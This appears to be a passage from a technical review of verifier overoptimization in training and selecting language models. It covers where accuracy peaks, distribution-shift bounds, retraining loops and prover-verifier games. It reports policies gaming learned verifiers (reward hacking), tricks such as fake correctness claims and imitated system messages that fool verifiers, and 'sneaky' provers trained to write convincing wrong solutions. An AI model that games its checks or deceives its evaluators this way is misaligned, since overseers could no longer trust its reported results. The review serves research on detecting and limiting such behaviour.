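Gold rewards follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, whereas accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Once peak accuracy is close to that limit, more training data can't raise it much, though it can still delay or slow the decline that follows.

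The model also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison provides information only about the two responses in it. But mistakes in mathematics recur across problems. A label on a solution that assigns a quantity to the wrong person can help a verifier reject similar solutions to other problems, so each label may be more informative than the law implies.

A simple count nevertheless gives a similar relation between the amount of training data and the number of usable samples. Suppose a blind spot accounts for a fraction q of the prover's solutions. A training set of M random solutions contains qM examples of it on average, so blind spots much rarer than 1/M will usually be missing. In best-of-n, a blind spot that outranks correct solutions starts to dominate when n is around 1/q. Blind spots missing from the training data therefore dominate only when n approaches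 or exceeds M, and doubling M doubles the n at which this happens. This assumes that the verifier can learn the mistake from a handful of examples.

The one measured peak with known training data falls far short of this. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on about 750,000 labeled solutions, but accuracy peaked at 400 samples. One likely reason is that the solutions covered only about 7,500 problems. If a new problem leads to a mistake that none of the training problems did, more solutions to the old problems won't help the verifier catch it. The number and variety of problems may therefore matter more than the number of labels, but no experiment described here varies the two separately and measures the peak.

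### Higher accuracy and a later peak

Most studies of verifier size report accuracy at a fixed number of samples, which is a poor guide to where the peak is. A better verifier can have an earlier peak. The table compares three verifiers in the three-class example, where 30 percent of the prover's solutions are correct. The first gives a high score to only a third of the correct solutions and scores the rest the same as ordinary wrong ones. The second, the original verifier, gives all correct solutions a high score. With both, one solution in 1,000 is deceptive, and these solutions score highest. The third is like the second, but one solution in 10,000 is deceptive.

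| Verifier | Accuracy at n = 4 | Peak at n = | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes a third of correct solutions | 48.8% | 42 | 95.0% | 36.8% |
| Recognizes all correct solutions | 75.7% | 16 | 98.1% | 36.8% |
| Also has a tenth of the blind spot | 76.0% | 23 | 99.7% | 90.5% |

Replacing the first verifier with the second raises accuracy at small n and moves the peak from 42 samples to 16. The better verifier needs fewer samples to find a correct solution, so the harm from extra samples outweighs the benefit sooner. At n = 1,000, the two verifiers perform equally badly. Shrinking the blind spot has almost no effect at n = 4 and moves the peak only slightly, but it prevents most of the later decline. Developers therefore need the whole gold curve to judge whether a larger verifier is safer to optimize against.

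### Larger verifiers are usually more accurate

Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on different numbers of GSM8K problems and had each choose among 100 solutions. With few training problems, using a verifier was no better than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model. The researchers think the verifiers memorized the correct final answers before they learned to recognize sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter one to outperform its fine-tuned counterpart. This suggests that larger verifiers need less data, but the model generating the solutions was the same size as the verifier in these runs, and the larger pair had only one run.

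When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the prover and verifier separately, a large prover with a small verifier did much better than a small prover with a large verifier. They suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse clues to separate a prover's good solutions from its bad ones, instead of checking them thoroughly. A wider search is likely to exploit such clues. But they measured the fall in performance beyond 400 samples only for the 6-billion-parameter verifier, so their results don't show whether a larger one would have peaked later.

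Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced overfitting without adding data. It greatly improved verifiers that make a single estimate at the end of a solution, which then did about as well as verifiers that make an estimate after every token.

The more recent *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* compares two verifiers trained on the same 31,701 labeled solutions, one starting from Qwen2.5-7B and the other from Qwen3-32B. On 184 hard geometry problems with 16 samples each, verifier-weighted voting was right 53.4 percent of the time with the smaller verifier and 57.6 percent with the larger, compared with 42.9 percent for a plain majority vote. The gap between the verifiers is about eight problems, and the larger verifier belongs to a newer model family, so size may not explain all of it.

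That comparison doesn't locate a peak either, since it covers one sample size and uses voting, which limits the damage from a single overrated solution. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter verifier reached its limit on 441 harder problems. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3 to 68.9 percent, but accuracy with the verifier barely rose, staying at about 38 percent, and had not started to fall.

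### Larger verifiers are harder to fool on average

Huang and colleagues measured robustness more directly, using the fake answers described earlier. They tried 13 kinds of trick on models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of fake answers the verifier accepted, averaged over all 13 tricks. The second is the percentage for the trick that worked best against that verifier.

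| Model family | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2 / 12.5 | 3.7 / 11.5 | 2.2 / 16.4 | 2.6 / 16.6 | 1.2 / 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 12.3 / 25.5 | 8.6 / 42.9 | 1.6 / 4.9 | 1.8 / 7.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 23.7 / 77.9 | 22.8 / 61.6 | – | – | 12.0 / 37.8 |

The averages fall with size in every family, though not at every step. In the general Qwen2.5 family, the average falls to a fifth of its starting value, but the success rate of the best trick hardly changes. The tricks that work also vary with model size. The 32-billion-parameter model accepted 16.6 percent of the answers that contained only a claim of correctness and a vague explanation, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted none. The 72-billion-parameter model was most vulnerable to text imitating a system message.

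For reinforcement learning, the best trick matters more than the average one, because a policy that finds it can use it on every problem. Even a trick that usually fails can be worth using on hard problems. But the policy would first have to produce the trick by chance, and it is much less likely to produce an imitation system message that way than a stray "{".

The type of model and its training had a larger effect than size. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model, accepted ten times as many fake answers as the general model of the same size, and about twice as many as a general model with 1.5 billion parameters. The half-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted 0.1 percent of fake answers on average.

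None of these figures measures the peak, because the tricks were fixed in advance and no prover optimized against most of these verifiers. A low acceptance rate shows that a verifier resists known tricks, but a policy may discover others.

### A smaller judge with an earlier peak

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared two verifier sizes in actual training. They trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO to write short Python programs for 374 problems from the MBPP dataset, each with three unit tests. A language model read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, without running them. The reward was the share of tests it predicted would pass. The gold reward, measured by running the tests on 90 other problems, was the share of tests passed, with a penalty for responses that contained no properly marked code. It was 0.487 before training.

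| Verifier used in training | Best gold reward | Reached at step | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 39 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 179 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests (average of four runs) | 0.900 | 209 | 0.884 |

With the smaller judge, the gold reward peaked early and then declined while the judge's own reward kept rising. With the larger judge, the gold reward peaked higher and much later, then barely declined. Even when the tests themselves were the reward, the score fell 1.6 points after its peak, so overoptimization may not explain all of the smaller judge's 5.2-point drop.

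Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of the correct programs their policy wrote, but the smaller judge had lower precision. Plesner and colleagues point out that precision also depends on the policy, since a policy that writes fewer correct programs gives the judge more wrong ones to accept. Random errors did far less damage on the same task. Reversing all the rewards in a random 30 percent of groups lowered performance by about 2 points, while using the smaller judge lowered it by about 20. The policy may have learned to trigger the smaller judge's errors, which would explain the difference, but the researchers did not identify a specific exploit, and the judge may also have made more errors than the random reversals introduced.

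This is the most direct evidence here that a larger correctness verifier can delay the peak, but it comes from one run per judge. The larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does no more computation per token than the smaller one. Its advantage may come from what the extra parameters store, or from differences in how the two models were trained.

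The rubric experiments gave a similar result. The policy peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and was still improving when training ended under the strong one, though the weak verifier's size is not public. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments with process verifiers, however, policies exploited both a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter verifier.

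## Why a verifier loses accuracy as the prover changes

A verifier's error rate depends on whose solutions it scores. Developers usually train and test a verifier on solutions from the base policy, but selection and reinforcement learning produce a different mix of solutions. The verifier can do much worse on that mix even though its weights haven't changed.

### Familiar errors and unfamiliar solutions

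Suppose the base policy solves 90 percent of problems by algebra and 10 percent by trial and error. The verifier misjudges 2 percent of the algebraic solutions and 20 percent of the trial-and-error solutions, so its overall error rate is 3.8 percent. If training leads the policy to use trial and error 60 percent of the time, the error rate rises to 12.8 percent. The verifier's accuracy on each type of solution is unchanged, but the policy now produces more of the type that the verifier misjudges more often.

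The policy may also begin to write solutions of a type that hardly occurs in the verifier's training data, so the verifier has to extrapolate when it scores them. This probably happened with the long, repetitive solutions in Cheng and colleagues' collapsed run. The policy's solutions can also differ from the training data before any optimization. Snell and colleagues suspected such a mismatch when best-of-n with PaLM 2 easily exploited a verifier trained on GPT-4's solutions.

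A developer can use old test results to predict how much a familiar error will grow. In the example, reweighting the base policy's test solutions to 40 percent algebra and 60 percent trial and error gives a predicted error rate of 12.8 percent. If people then check the new policy's solutions and find that the verifier misjudges 20 percent, the other 7.2 points come from something the old test set did not represent. The method works only if the developer sorts the solutions by the features that affect the verifier's accuracy.

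The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar solutions is gradual. The base policy assigns almost any text some tiny probability, so an unfamiliar solution is usually one that was too rare to appear in the verifier's training examples.

### How far an error can spread

Let ε be the share of base-policy solutions that the verifier misjudges. For each solution y, let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which optimization has changed its probability. The new prover's share of misjudged solutions is then exactly

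e = ε × (average of w over the base policy's misjudged solutions).

Statisticians call this a change of measure, because it expresses an average over the new prover's solutions as a weighted average over the old ones. If no solution's probability rises by more than a factor W, it follows that

e ≤ Wε.

For best-of-n, W is at most n, so with ε = 1 percent, best-of-16 returns a misjudged solution at most 16 percent of the time. In the worst case, every misjudged solution outscores every correctly judged one, and best-of-16 returns a misjudged solution whenever the 16 samples include one, which happens 14.9 percent of the time. In practice, some misjudged solutions are correct ones with low scores, and selection makes those rarer.

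The bound also shows that an ordinary accuracy test guarantees little under best-of-n selection. If a verifier makes no mistakes on 500 random base-policy solutions, its true error rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The error share could still be as high as 9.6 percent under best-of-16 and 60 percent under best-of-100. To guarantee at most 5 percent under best-of-100 with the same confidence, the verifier would have to judge about 6,000 such solutions without a mistake.

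Reinforcement learning has no such fixed W, and small changes in token probability compound over a long solution. If training makes each of 500 tokens 3 percent more likely, the whole solution becomes 2.6 million times as likely. With W that large, the bound is useless unless the error is rarer than one in 2.6 million. The error may still not spread, because the solutions that gained so much probability may all be correct.

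A bound based on the chi-squared divergence (χ²) replaces the largest factor with an average. The divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy.

1. Let b(y) be 1 if the verifier misjudges y and 0 otherwise. Under the base policy, b averages ε and w averages 1.
2. The increase e − ε is therefore the base policy's average of (w − 1)(b − ε).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the square root of the average of (w − 1)² times the average of (b − ε)². The second of these averages is ε(1 − ε).

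The result is

e ≤ ε + √( ε(1 − ε) · χ² ).

For best-of-16 without tied scores, χ² is 7.3 and the chi-squared bound is 28 percent, weaker than the 16 percent from the simpler argument. The chi-squared bound helps when a few solutions have become far more likely but are still rare. A solution whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million raises W to a million but adds only about 1 to χ².

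In the earlier bound ε√C on a verifier's average error, C is χ² + 1 and ε is a root-mean-square error. Huang and colleagues also measure error on the base policy's solutions in their analysis of best-of-n. They caution that this may not be the tightest measure, so guarantees based on it can be too pessimistic.

### Why a small KL divergence gives little protection

Many training runs limit KL divergence instead. The table shows the largest possible share of misjudged solutions from the new prover under three KL limits, depending on how rare these errors were initially.

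| Share under the base policy | W = 16 | χ² = 10 | KL = 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 32% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.32% | 9.5% |

The three limits are arbitrary, so the columns are useful mainly for comparing how fast the permitted share falls as an error becomes rarer. Making an error 10,000 times rarer divides the share by 10,000 under the limit on W, by about 100 under the limit on χ², and by less than 4 under the KL limit.

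KL divergence is the new prover's average of ln w, and the logarithm shrinks large factors drastically. If an error's share grows from ε to e and all other solutions keep their relative proportions, the divergence is

e · ln(e/ε) + (1 − e) · ln( (1 − e)/(1 − ε) ).

In the last row, the error has become 95,000 times as common. The natural logarithm of that factor is 11.5, and its weight in the average is 9.5 percent, so it adds only about one nat.

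Training software usually reports the average divergence over many problems, which can make large changes on a few problems even harder to see. If the probability of an error on one problem rises from one in a million to 1, the divergence there is 13.8 nats. If this happens on one problem in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average is 0.14 nats.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues on similar grounds that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when the reward model's training data is fixed. It distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting because the policy determines which responses it generates, and a fixed dataset can't show how good the responses missing from it would have been. An algorithm that relies on the learned reward everywhere therefore needs data that covers every policy it might reach, while a more cautious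 one needs data that covers only one good policy.

### Accurate on the base policy, inaccurate on the trained one

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, tested one verifier on solutions from both the base policy and the policy trained against that verifier. They used an artificial task to control how varied the base policy's solutions were.

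Each problem gives five numbers from 1 to 10. A hidden rule, 2x + 5, assigns a value to each number, and a response is correct if it contains those values consecutively and in order. For 1, 2, 5, 3, 8, the response must contain 7, 9, 15, 11, 21. The researchers built base policies by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, on output from a mixture of simple hand-written programs. Some programs nearly always gave the right sequence at once, while others made several attempts. Changing the mixture changed the diversity of the solutions but kept average performance roughly the same.

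The verifier was another copy of GPT-2 XL. It learned from labeled base-policy responses to predict where the correct sequence first appears in a response, if at all. The policy then trained against this verifier for 20,000 steps with a KL penalty.

As the base policy became less diverse, the verifier became more accurate on the base policy's solutions but was inaccurate on the trained policy's. A developer who tested it only on the base policy would have thought the less diverse data produced a better verifier. With the least diverse base policies, reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning the model on correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues attribute this mainly to the verifier's loss of accuracy.

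Low diversity could cause this in two ways. It makes other solutions rarer under the base policy, so a policy that moves to them has larger values of w. It also lets a verifier score well by relying on features that all the base policy's solutions share. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and a task with a five-number answer is far simpler than mathematical reasoning. Still, the result adds a reason to keep a prover's samples varied when collecting verifier training data, as Cobbe and colleagues did by stopping fine-tuning after two epochs.

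A theorem in the same paper bounds the verifier's average error on solutions of a given length. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of labeled solutions, so ten times as many labels cut it to a tenth. The theorem covers only solutions from the base policy, and the trained policy can amplify whatever error remains.

Setlur and colleagues also varied response length while keeping the number of labels fixed. The verifier's accuracy first improved, because longer responses more often contained a correct sequence to learn from, then declined as its position became harder to predict. Policies trained with the true reward did better than those trained with the verifier, so they attribute most of the shortfall to verifier errors. They suggest using more labeled data for longer responses.

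### Stronger provers make less obvious mistakes

A prover can also become harder to verify simply by becoming more capable. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models write solutions and judge each other's without seeing the correct answers. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, as well as others in general knowledge and verbal reasoning. When measuring how often verifiers rejected wrong solutions, the researchers used only problems that every prover got wrong at least once, so that they could compare provers fairly.

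Verifiers accepted a far larger share of wrong solutions from stronger provers than from weaker ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 83 percent for Qwen3-32B. The overall pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers, including in a separate test with reasoning models. Verifiers accepted only a slightly larger share of correct solutions from stronger provers.

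Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the types of mistakes provers make. Weaker provers more often contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. A stronger prover may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. When the researchers had a language model check the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those from stronger provers.

A verifier's false positive rate can rise without more of its verdicts being wrong. The table combines the two measured false positive rates with invented figures for the provers' accuracy and for how often the verifier accepts correct solutions.

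| | Weaker prover | Stronger prover |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 32% | 83% |
| Verdicts that are right | 79% | 82% |
| Accuracy among accepted solutions | 66% | 83% |

The verifier's overall accuracy is higher with the stronger prover because it sees fewer wrong solutions, but it is almost useless as a filter, raising that prover's accuracy by less than 3 points, compared with 26 for the weaker one. It would also be a weaker training reward, because the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, which sets the speed of learning in Rad and colleagues' model of random errors, falls from 0.63 to 0.15. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy during training could miss this decline.

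In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2-72B score solutions to GSM8K problems and kept the highest-scoring ones. This filtering raised accuracy by 24.9 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter prover, 21.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter prover, 11.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter prover, and 2.4 points for Qwen2-72B's own solutions. Part of the decline is unavoidable, since a prover that is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points. The trend was less regular for Llama-2 models, with gains of 8.4, 9.2 and 4.9 points from the smallest prover to the largest.

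A larger verifier may not restore the benefit of verification when the prover is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank as the prover became stronger. With strong provers, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

These experiments compare different provers, not one policy at different stages of training. Qwen3-32B differs from Llama-3.1-8B in much more than strength. It also comes from the same developer as the verifier in that comparison, and related models may make similar mistakes and miss them in each other's work. The verifiers also weren't trained on a weaker prover's solutions, so the results don't show what happens when a prover's solutions move away from its verifier's training data. They do suggest that even a policy that improves without finding any exploit may produce wrong solutions that its verifier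 is worse at catching.

Song and colleagues come closer to following a single prover. They repeatedly trained a model on its own solutions that it had filtered itself, and the benefit of filtering fell to about zero within a few rounds. But the verifier changed along with the prover, and the solutions became less diverse, so the cause of the drop isn't clear.

### Few measurements during training

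Very few studies have tracked a learned verifier's false positive rate on one policy throughout reinforcement learning. Tests on fixed sets of solutions may understate how many exploitable false positives a policy produces, but Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, reports that nobody had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. The survey describes two results that come close to such a measurement. Cui and colleagues found that a process verifier trained in advance lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. He and colleagues ran training with the policy's own most common answer in place of an answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

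The most complete record comes from Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors in a program that checked sums. At every training step, they calculated the program's false positive and false negative rates from the 256 solutions the policy had just written. The version that accepted approximate answers was soon accepting almost every wrong one, because the policy's wrong answers had moved into the range it accepted. Extrapolation can't explain this rise in false positives, since the program's rule never changed and involved no learning.

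The same experiments show that a changing prover can make a verifier more accurate. The program that rejected English answers started with a false negative rate near 100 percent, which dropped quickly as the policy learned to get around the rule. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts and penalizes those it wrongly rejects, so the false positive rate tends to rise while the false negative rate falls.

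*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the most detailed evidence for learned verifiers. Its exploitation rate rose under the weak verifier, but that rate leaves out the criteria the verifier correctly refused to credit, so it is not a false positive rate. The paper's breakdown of errors by cause still helps to distinguish familiar errors from unfamiliar solutions. The most common error, at 33 percent, was crediting a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. The next, at 21 percent, was crediting a response for being on the right general topic. These proportions barely changed during training, which suggests that the policy mostly triggered more of the errors the verifier already made. However, the categories are broad, so a new kind of exploit could have been counted in an existing category.

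Verifier errors don't always become more common as the prover changes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports C. Zhang's preregistered experiment, mentioned earlier, with incomplete tests for programs. The main measure was the share of groups in which only wrongly accepted programs earned a reward. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically clear increase in that share over 800 training steps, and the share of correct programs rose throughout.

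The result is stronger for one of the two model families tested, where the experiment would probably have detected an increase of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. For the other family, it could reliably detect only an increase of about 8 points. The policies trained on the same 250 tasks throughout, and other tasks might have offered easier exploits.

The experiment also shows that false positives are hard to measure. Across three model families, 7,148 programs passed the original tests but failed a stricter set, and closer checking confirmed errors in only 52 percent of them. Counting every program that failed the stricter tests as a false positive would have given almost twice the number of confirmed errors.

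## Retraining the verifier on the prover's new solutions

A verifier loses accuracy as the prover moves away from the solutions in the verifier's training data. An obvious remedy is to label the new solutions and retrain on them, in a loop with four steps:

1. Sample solutions from the current prover.
2. Obtain trusted labels for them from an answer key, human annotators or a much stronger judge.
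3. Update the verifier on the labeled solutions.
4. Train the prover against the updated verifier, then return to step 1.

In reinforcement learning, step 1 adds almost no work because the policy already writes solutions. Labeling usually takes the most work. A program can check final answers easily, but labeling each step of a solution requires annotators or many continuations. Step 3 adds another model to train, and step 4 may mean repeating a whole reinforcement learning run.

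If an answer key covers every training problem, a developer could use it to reward the policy directly. Retraining a verifier is then worthwhile only if it can do something the key can't, such as give credit for individual steps or judge later problems without known answers. When people supply the labels, the verifier lets the developer use a few thousand human judgments to score millions of solutions.

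The loop can fail even when labels are available. A verifier that trains only on the latest solutions may lose its ability to detect an old error. Once it penalizes answers such as "{", the policy stops writing them, so later training sets contain no examples, and the verifier may start giving such answers high scores again.

The prover can also find a new error between verifier updates. Suppose an exploit starts at one solution in 10,000 and its odds double every 10 prover updates. It makes up half of all solutions after about 133 updates. If the developer labels 1,000 solutions at every prover update, they have a 98 percent chance of catching an example within 20 updates, while the exploit is still rare. If they label solutions only every 200 updates, the exploit can make up most solutions before the next labeling.

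### Step rewards from answer checks

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update a process verifier at every training step without any step labels. They call the method PRIME (it is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name). It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which the verifier is itself a language model, π_φ, and scores a solution y by

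r(y) = β ln( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is 0.05. Training pushes σ(r(y)) toward 1 for solutions with correct answers and toward 0 for the rest, as with an ordinary outcome verifier. But a text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score splits into a reward for each token yₜ given the tokens before it:

r(yₜ) = β ln( π_φ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) ).

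For the verifier to give a solution a 90 percent chance of being correct, r(y) must equal ln 9, or 2.2. The solution's log-probability must then be 44 nats higher under π_φ than under π_ref. Over 400 tokens, that makes each token about 12 percent more likely on average. The answer label constrains only the total, so the credit may not go to the tokens that made the solution correct. Even so, additional training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the verifier in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

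In each PRIME iteration, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The verifier scores the solutions and then trains on them. The policy's advantage combines the verifier's token rewards with the answer check. Updating the verifier took 151 of the 680 seconds per iteration, which made each iteration 28 percent longer than it would be with answer checks alone.

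Cui and colleagues compared this verifier with one they had pretrained on 500,000 solutions from other models. They measured accuracy by checking whether the verifier scored correct solutions from the current policy above wrong ones. The pretrained verifier's accuracy started high, then gradually fell during training when they froze it and rose when they updated it. The verifier that started as a copy of the policy's starting model initially gave every token a reward of zero, yet it led to the best policy. The researchers suspect it did well because it had trained only on the policy's own solutions.

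After 240 steps, the PRIME policy averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 percent for a policy trained on answer checks alone and 28.8 percent before reinforcement learning. All the PRIME runs also rewarded correct answers directly, which limited what a policy could gain by exploiting the verifier. The comparison between frozen and updated verifiers shows that a frozen verifier becomes less accurate and less useful, but it doesn't test whether updates would prevent a collapse if the verifier supplied the whole reward.

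### Reusing old labels

When new labels are unavailable, a developer can try to make better use of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that even unlimited labels on the base policy's outputs may produce the wrong reward model for a later policy.

If a reward model can't fit the gold reward everywhere, more labels from the base policy may not make it accurate for a new policy. Suppose the gold reward depends only on a solution's length x, in thousands of words, and equals 2x − x², so the best length is 1. The reward model can learn only a straight line. The base policy's lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the best-fitting line has a slope of +1, so the model rewards longer solutions. The policy then moves to lengths between 1 and 2, where the best-fitting line has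 a slope of −1. More labels from the base policy only make the estimate of +1 more precise. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because it doesn't approach the right value for the new policy as the data grows.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. For a pair of responses a and b from the base policy π₀, the weight under the current policy π is

w = π(a)π(b) / ( π₀(a)π₀(b) ).

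Multiplying each pair's loss by w applies the change of measure described earlier, so the weighted loss on the old pairs estimates the loss on new pairs from π. The method reuses the existing labels and needs no new samples.

Weighting increases the estimation error. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight W, while sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes about a hundred times as much data. Weighting also can't make up for solutions missing from the old data. In the length example, no old solution is longer than 1, so there is nothing to reweight beyond that length.

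To keep the weights under control, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The method therefore applies only a small part of the correction that the theory calls for.

They tested it on summaries and chatbot responses, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They retrained the proxy after every 100,000 training samples and measured how often the gold model scored the policy's response higher than a reference response. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that wrote summaries, this win rate rose from 62.9 percent with standard PPO to 73.6 percent with two retrainings and the same total number of samples. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, it rose from 64.9 to 79.8 percent. The chatbot gains were about 3 points.

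Much of the improvement probably comes from another change. At each retraining, the method also resets the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the base policy. The researchers tested the parts separately, with one run each:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| New KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
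| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone gives most of the gain from one retraining. The remaining 1 to 4 points are hard to distinguish from noise. In another set of single runs, the win rate was 74.3 percent with the power set to 0.001, 70.0 percent with 0.003 and 74.3 percent with 0.01.

Another option is to use unlabeled samples. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on labeled data from one domain while also training its internal representations of labeled and unlabeled data to be indistinguishable. They prove that the error on the unlabeled domain is at most the error on the labeled one plus a multiple of the distance between the two distributions. When they transferred preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 66.1 percent. The method could backfire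 if the policy exploits its verifier, because removing the differences between old and new solutions may also remove the features that reveal the exploit.

### Four rounds with new labels

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the full loop for four rounds with preference reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these labels, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

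In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the base policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The proxy's training data mattered a great deal. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, helped less. The sample did only slightly better than the newest labels, so keeping examples of old errors seems to have contributed little here. By the last round, the pooled data was four times as large as either alternative, which may explain most of its advantage.

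Combining the proxies from different rounds was less effective. Averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. But with 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooled data.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the base policy was the most reliable. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model couldn't fix this, partly because the policy's responses had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

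More rounds of retraining may not make the process converge. In the length example, a reward model trained only on the latest solutions would reward length, then penalize it, then reward it again, and the policy would alternate between long and short solutions. Training on both sets of solutions together gives a reward that doesn't depend on length, which stops the alternation but doesn't lead the policy to the best length. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

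### A prover trained to be wrong and convincing

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a prover to look for a verifier's errors, which an ordinary prover finds by accident. The prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, receives either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role with each grade-school math problem. In both roles it earns reward for convincing the verifier, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

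In each round, the researchers first train a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the base prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Then they train the prover in both roles against that verifier. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training data carries over. The researchers use an answer key to label solutions as correct or wrong, and they train the two models on separate halves of the problems.

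The first sneaky provers fooled the verifier with crude errors. One solution from round 0 contains the equations 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33. By round 3, a typical wrong solution contained a single slip. In one problem, two roommates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs 50 dollars a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. They need three gallons, so each should pay 75 dollars. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounds up to four gallons, which brings each roommate's share to 100 dollars. GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions showed the same trend. The average passage became sounder, while the worst one stayed bad.

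The sneaky prover also needed more training steps in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions. Because the helpful and sneaky roles share weights, Kirchner and colleagues checked this by training separate attackers, with three different reward rules, against the verifiers from five rounds. The outcome depended on the verifier's size, measured as its pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

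| Relative size of verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks found exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal to the prover | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

The researchers suspect that the smallest verifier was too weak to check solutions, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They caution that they did not tune the settings for each size.

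A second experiment used the ordinary loop, without roles, and rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. Each round ended when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. After each round, the researchers added solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. Overoptimization generally set in later with each round, though one verifier size lost some of its gains. This is direct evidence that retraining a correctness verifier can delay the peak in the prover's accuracy. But the gains did not always carry over to other attacks, and the sneaky attackers sometimes broke later verifiers at least as quickly as earlier ones.

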